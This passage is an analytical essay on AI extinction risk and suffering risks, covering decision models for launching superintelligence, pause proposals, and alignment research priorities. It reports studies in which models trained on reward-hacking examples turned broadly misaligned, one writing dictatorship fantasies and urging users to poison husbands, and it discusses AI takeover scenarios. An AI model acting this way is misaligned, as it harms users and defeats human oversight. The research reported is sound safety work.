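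This is a reasonable defence of simple models, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy. But small changes to the assumptions alter the results a great deal. One reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%.

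Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could instead represent the fraction of people who die. Under the simple model, killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% very long lives would then be acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

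### Economists' models

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones studies a related problem: how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner should tolerate a much larger total risk.

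Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They divide the probability of doom into four steps. Let p₁ be the chance that AI capable of all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes control, p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI fails to correct its goals as circumstances change. Then

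p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each chance is 50%, the total is about 19%. The second term matters because an AI that starts out well can still lead to disaster later.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much of this risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They measure the value of consumption C, in multiples of a subsistence level, by

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

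where θ represents risk aversion. If θ is above 1, which they consider realistic, the value has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1), so even unlimited wealth is worth only so much. They find that the planner should pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop the technology if the risk can't be eliminated. This can change if θ is 1 or less and there is no ceiling.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that AI would raise consumption from 10 to 1,000. At θ = 2, the value of consumption would rise only from 0.9 to 0.999, so a single gamble on AI is worth taking only if the risk of death is below about 10%. At θ = 1, value is the logarithm of consumption, so it would triple, and the threshold would be about 67%.

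Bostrom reaches a more favourable conclusion largely because superintelligence saves people from dying in his model, while in Growiec and Prettner's it makes them richer. Someone who already lives comfortably would gain little from having a hundred times as much money but may gain a lot from another thousand years of life.

Neither model has an outcome below zero. Growiec and Prettner require consumption to stay at or above subsistence, so life is never worse than death, which they value at zero. They mention physical and mental suffering in a dystopia under AI rule, but they model it as part of a growing risk to humanity's existence, not as a negative value. If their model allowed a life worse than death, and wealth had a ceiling, even a small chance of that life would be enough to reject launch. In the example, if the bad life is ten times as far below zero as life without AI is above it,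 and there is no risk of death, the highest acceptable chance of that life is about 1% at θ = 2 and 15% at θ = 1.

### Calls to slow down or pause

Some people who call for a pause would reject an immediate launch even on Bostrom's assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, consider doom almost certain. If they put its probability above 97%, their estimate implies that launching at once would shorten life expectancy, even without considering future generations or outcomes worse than death. Someone who puts the risk of death at 20% would need another reason, such as one of those concerns, to support a long pause.

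A more moderate proposal is to slow development. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September 2026. Haggstrom criticised him for insisting in an earlier essay that developers must keep pushing forward. Suppose a slowdown delayed the launch by two years and safety work cut every risk by 10% a year. With an initial x of 20% and no risk of anything worse, the delay would lower life expectancy by about two years. With an additional y of 1% and a b of 10, it would add the equivalent of about 33 good years per person.

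Bostrom would prefer most of any slowdown to come after AGI exists, when he expects each month of research to achieve more. Slowing down earlier could still be right if today's systems are similar enough to AGI for research on them to be just as useful, or if competition would make a later pause impossible.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire, several of which could increase the risk of a future worse than death. Enforcing the pause might require a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI into military hands, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups. Countries might also go to war over accusations of cheating.

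These dangers depend on who pauses. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions without new state powers, but Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries a higher risk that the government itself will stage a coup. An international ban with strict inspections could prevent a secret military race, but enforcing it might eventually lead to a global tyranny. A ban without strict enforcement would leave AI to the least cooperative states.

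Under the extended formula, a badly designed pause could leave people worse off. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of death, x, from 20% to 10% but raises y from 1% to 2%. If b is 1, the pause is clearly worthwhile, since it lowers x + y(1 + b) from 0.22 to 0.14. If b is 10, the pause raises the sum from 0.31 to 0.32, so people would be slightly worse off even before counting those who died while they waited.

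## Which actions the wager supports

Suppose an action raises the probability of a good future by α and the probability of a worse-than-extinction future by β. In the three-outcome model, it changes expected value by α − βb, where b is the badness ratio. If β is positive, the action helps only when b is below α/β. If α is at least zero and β is at most zero, the action doesn't lower expected value, however large b is.

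Nobody has measured α or β for a real project, so the table gives only the likely directions. Here "the badness of failure" means how bad things are on average if the future goes wrong, whether through extinction or something worse.

| Action | Survival | Good share | Badness of failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General alignment research | Up | Probably up | Could rise or fall | Arguments both ways, little direct evidence |
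| Keeping an AI's goals far from the reverse of human values | Little change | Up | Down | Argument only |
| Preventing malicious AI personalities | Little change | Up | Down | Experiments on current language models |
| Research on AI conflict | Probably up | Up | Down | Game theory and a few experiments |
| Limits on concentrated power | Unclear | Probably up | Probably down | History and argument |
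| Protection for digital minds | Little change | Up if they can suffer | Down if they can suffer | Argument that rests on an open question |
| Building knowledge before acting | No direct effect | Depends on what people learn | Depends on what people learn | Decision theory |

### Alignment research as a risk and a cure

Alignment research should make it less likely that AI kills everyone, but it could also turn some indifferent AIs into near misses. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues for a different concern, that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. In his view, the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers and the ease with which people could then build dangerous technologies, and this danger remains even if an AI does what its users want.

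The main reason for optimism comes from Sotala and Gloor (2017), who argued that superintelligence could prevent astronomical suffering as well as cause it. A civilisation could spread something like factory farming through space without building a superintelligence, and a superintelligence with humane goals might be able to stop this. Sotala and Gloor expected some AI safety work to reduce both extinction risks and s-risks, and thought there might also be safeguards specific to s-risks.

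An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose research moves five percentage points of probability from failure to success, and another 0.3 points from failure to a near miss. If all the other failures mean extinction, the research raises expected value only if b is below about 17. If instead 4% of those failures would have been worse than extinction, the research also prevents about 0.21 points of such outcomes, and the threshold rises to about 57. If the research added only 0.2 points of near misses, it would slightly reduce the total probability of an outcome worse than extinction, so it would raise expected value at any b.

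For someone with a high b, the value of alignment research therefore depends on whether it creates more terrible futures than it prevents. Nobody knows whether it does, so it makes sense to look for kinds of alignment research that are less likely to produce near misses.

### Keeping an AI's goals far from the reverse of human values

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky argues that designers should stay far away from any design that could lead an AI to produce something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He calls an AI that does this a hyperexistential risk. An AI with an exact representation of human values is too close to Tomasik's SignFlip. That representation also identifies the worst possible outcome, which is the most effective threat against the AI.

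Designers might add a decoy that works like a surrogate goal, such as making the AI's worst possible event the writing of a particular meaningless code on paper. But the AI could see that nobody would write the code if the AI's goals didn't single it out, and so leave the decoy out of any successor it built. To fix this, Yudkowsky proposes choosing an unimportant event that would happen at least once anyway, and weighting it so that the AI spends only a little effort on preventing it. The weight is hard to set, because the decoy must still outweigh V if the AI's goals flip.

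He prefers to give the first powerful AIs limited tasks and to withhold a full picture of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Such an AI would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. If its goal were reversed, nothing in the AI would single out torture as a target. An AI that learns from labelled examples could get some of the same protection if people gave death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, because after a reversal it would have no reason to prefer torture to death.

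Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep a wider safety margin against outcomes worse than extinction than against extinction itself. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a few errors away from one that could destroy it. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people, and very few would require keeping them alive to suffer. Avoiding those few goals should require little sacrifice.

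This reasoning is persuasive for an AI that engineers build from explicit parts, but harder to apply to language models, which have already learned from human writing what people consider evil. The principle also conflicts with some other advice, such as Forethought's recommendation to work on giving AI good values as well as on keeping it under control and open to correction. Developers could ease the conflict by building limited AIs first and working on value learning later, if they have time for both.

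### Making failure indifferent rather than malicious

Some alignment failures are much worse than others. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Niels Warncke writes that if AIs end up misaligned, it would be better if they were indifferent to people than malicious. He would also prefer them to stay out of space and to cooperate. Work toward these outcomes can reduce the probability of the worst futures without making a good one any more likely.

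The agenda concerns personas, which are groups of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from, so training that rewards one trait may bring out the others. The organisation's researchers worked on the original emergent misalignment experiments and have since looked for less obvious causes. In one study on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications, Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry to score well under a flawed grading system. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model only on unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers to the original test questions 15.9% of the time. Removing harmful examples from the training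 data may therefore not be enough to prevent misalignment.

One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove it before using the model. This puts less pressure on the model's general character to change, because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour. In a toy test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model used capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

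Later work by the same group found problems with it. Part of the apparent benefit arose because models tied what they had learned to the exact wording of the training prompt. When the researchers varied the wording, good and bad traits both carried over better. Prompts similar to the original instruction could also bring the unwanted trait back. A newer version pairs examples known to be safe with a variety of ordinary prompts during training. Safe examples made up only 5% of the data, but repeating them until they filled a quarter of the training reduced this leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data.

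These results show that developers can partly steer the character of current models. They are much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable AI would be sadistic. Warncke, Maxime Riché and Daniel Tan acknowledge in *A case for model persona research* that trying to suppress such tendencies could be misguided, for instance if future AIs were perfectly rational maximisers. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that its experimental team has decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

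### Preventing conflict between AIs

The organisation's other main programme promotes safe Pareto improvements, which make conflict less damaging without changing who gets what. It held a workshop in February 2026 on what AI companies could do to encourage them, and published a research agenda in April. It plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule these arrangements out, settle open questions in the theory, and prepare AI systems to help with the research. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. He focuses on clear mistakes because a broader change to how AIs bargain could have large harmful side effects.

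Experiments suggest that training for competition can have such effects. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a language model for its own score in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent, then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one about sharing money. Selfishness is still far from spite, since a selfish agent won't accept a loss just to hurt someone. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether spite can emerge from games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but had not published the results when it described the work in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

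Training can also encourage cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained with a method called Advantage Alignment achieved higher joint payoffs across a range of social dilemmas, and greedy opponents still couldn't exploit them. This resistance to exploitation matters because an AI that always gives way would invite threats.

Of the actions in the table, conflict research has the clearest appeal across different values of b. A war between powerful AIs could kill everyone or cause deliberate suffering, so preventing such a war probably reduces both risks.

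### Power, digital minds and time to learn

Limits on concentrated power could stop a ruler from using loyal AI systems to make a tyranny permanent. Forethought suggests spreading power among the institutions that govern AGI, so that no single country or company dominates. It also proposes that major treaties lapse unless countries renew them, and that countries temporarily ban claims on resources in space. These measures would make a bad future easier to repair.

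Their effect on survival is less clear. If many groups control powerful AI, more people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and more parties can threaten one another. It may be safer to divide authority over a few systems, through courts, auditors and legislatures, than to distribute the systems themselves. Keeping malevolent people out of power would help too, but *What is malevolence?* points out that they can be hard to recognise, partly because malevolence comes in degrees and can coexist with moral convictions.

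Laws to protect digital minds would reduce suffering only if those minds can suffer. Rethink Priorities' *2025 results* (2025) describes a workshop at New York University that brought together academics and AI company staff to inform a model of digital consciousness. A law against cruelty to digital minds would leave people in control, but giving those minds the right to own property or vote could help a misaligned AI gain power and so make human survival less likely.

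The Center for Reducing Suffering also favours institutions that resist harmful lock-in, and wants planning to consider s-risks without letting them override every other moral concern. It works mainly through research, writing and teaching. In late 2025 it grew from three people to seven and prepared a newsletter, and Magnus Vinding finished the first draft of a book, *Compassionate Purpose*. Roy-Stang, one of the new staff, announced a six-week course on suffering-focused ethics for 2026. This work may bring more people into a very small field, but nobody can measure its effect on the far future.

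Both organisations also treat knowledge as a goal in itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls part of its work "strategic readiness", which means finding out when and how an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks, how it might backfire, and which events would show that it was time to act. Outsiders can't judge much of this research because it isn't public.

Knowledge is useful only if people can still act on it, so there is a reason to develop ways of slowing AI down before anyone decides to use them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their case in a report and recommended that the United States and China prepare ways to verify an agreement. Preparing to slow down is compatible with many views about b, although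 the institutions that enforce a slowdown could themselves concentrate power.

### Why people worried about s-risks reject causing extinction

If the expected value of survival is negative, the model ranks extinction above survival. Most people who take s-risks seriously still reject any attempt to cause extinction, for several independent reasons.

The most direct objection is that killing people is wrong. The wager ranks outcomes, but most moral views also limit what anyone may do to reach a better one. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs. Killing everyone would violate the rights of more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to live. Someone who gives great priority to reducing suffering can still accept this limit. The objection doesn't depend on estimates of the good share, g, or of b, so no forecast about AI could overturn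 it.

Moral uncertainty also supports restraint. A person who finds a suffering-focused view convincing should still allow some chance that it is mistaken, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. This argument isn't decisive on its own, because some ways of combining moral views give the most weight to whichever view has the highest stakes. It is more persuasive when combined with the prohibition on killing, which nearly every moral tradition shares.

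People with different values can also achieve more by cooperating. Suppose one group works to prevent extinction and another to prevent s-risks, and each has ten units of effort. If the second group opposed survival, their efforts would cancel out. If it does not oppose survival, and the first group gives one unit to s-risk work in return, nine units go to survival and eleven to preventing s-risks. The smaller group has more to lose from hostility, and people working on s-risks are greatly outnumbered.

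Some researchers extend this reasoning to agents they will never meet. If distant agents reason similarly, one's decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2023 Fundraiser* (2023) mentions this argument as a reason to act on a compromise between many agents' values, and to want AIs that cooperate well with agents whose values differ from theirs. The argument is much more speculative than the case for cooperating with one's neighbours.

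Finally, an attempt could backfire and leave survivors in a worse world, as argued by DiGiovanni and by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh. Someone is also more likely to reach the wrong answer when many people judge the same question separately. Suppose survival is good, and each of 100 people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is bad. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If each felt free to act alone, the most mistaken person would decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

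### The world destruction argument

Critics often object that negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, seems to favor extinction. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Since everyone who lives will suffer at some point, the theory seems to require the ruler to use it. Most people find this monstrous and conclude that the theory is false.

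Simon Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) argues that this is not a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well, because traditional utilitarianism has similar implications. It too favours destroying the world if the future contains more suffering than happiness. It can even require killing everyone in a paradise if someone could do so painlessly and replace them with happier beings, since the total would rise. Negative utilitarianism would not require this killing if nobody in the paradise suffered.

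Advanced AI makes the second case easier to imagine. If digital minds could produce even 1% more happiness than people from the same resources, traditional utilitarianism would favour replacing humanity, whatever people wanted.

A traditional utilitarian can reply that replacement at least achieves something positive, whereas destruction leaves an empty world. But this doesn't help the victims, who die either way. The traditional utilitarian can also reply that nobody could be sure the replacements would be happier, so in practice the theory would forbid the attempt. A negative utilitarian can likewise argue that their theory would in practice forbid trying to destroy the world, since a failed attempt could cause enormous suffering.

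The best reply is that negative utilitarianism would require killing everyone in more cases. Traditional utilitarianism requires it only if the future is bad overall or a better population is available, whereas negative utilitarianism requires it whenever destruction would prevent more suffering than any alternative, which includes many futures that most people would consider wonderful. Knutsson's central point still holds despite this difference. Anyone who rejects a theory because it could require killing everyone has a reason to reject both, and may do better to adopt a view that directly forbids such killing.

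### What robust choices cost

Preventing malicious personas, separating an AI's goals from their reverse, and reducing AI conflict look good for most values of g and b. If they work as intended, they reduce the danger of the worst futures without making good ones less likely. Checks on power also look good if they don't weaken protection against extinction, and so does general alignment research if it prevents at least as many terrible futures as it creates.

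Someone who chooses these projects may have less time for preventing extinction. If g = 0.99 and the chance of survival is 90%, the worst future has a probability of 0.9%. Suppose a team could either move 0.1 percentage points of probability from extinction to survival, or make some failures indifferent instead of malicious, which moves probability from the worst future to extinction. The table shows how much of the worst future's probability the second project must remove to be as valuable as the first.

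| b | Gain from extinction work | Share of the worst future's probability to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00098 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.00089 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.00049 | 0.1% |

At b = 1, a project that sounds safe on every assumption could still be a poor use of the team's time, because it would need to cut the danger by a ninth, which is a large reduction. At b = 50, it would need to cut the danger by only a thousandth.

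The two organisations have so far diverted little money from other causes. For 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000. In a field this small, an extra researcher may find important questions that nobody has studied, whereas far more people already work on extinction risk. That favours moving some people into s-risk research even at a fairly low b, but the advantage will shrink as the easiest questions run out.
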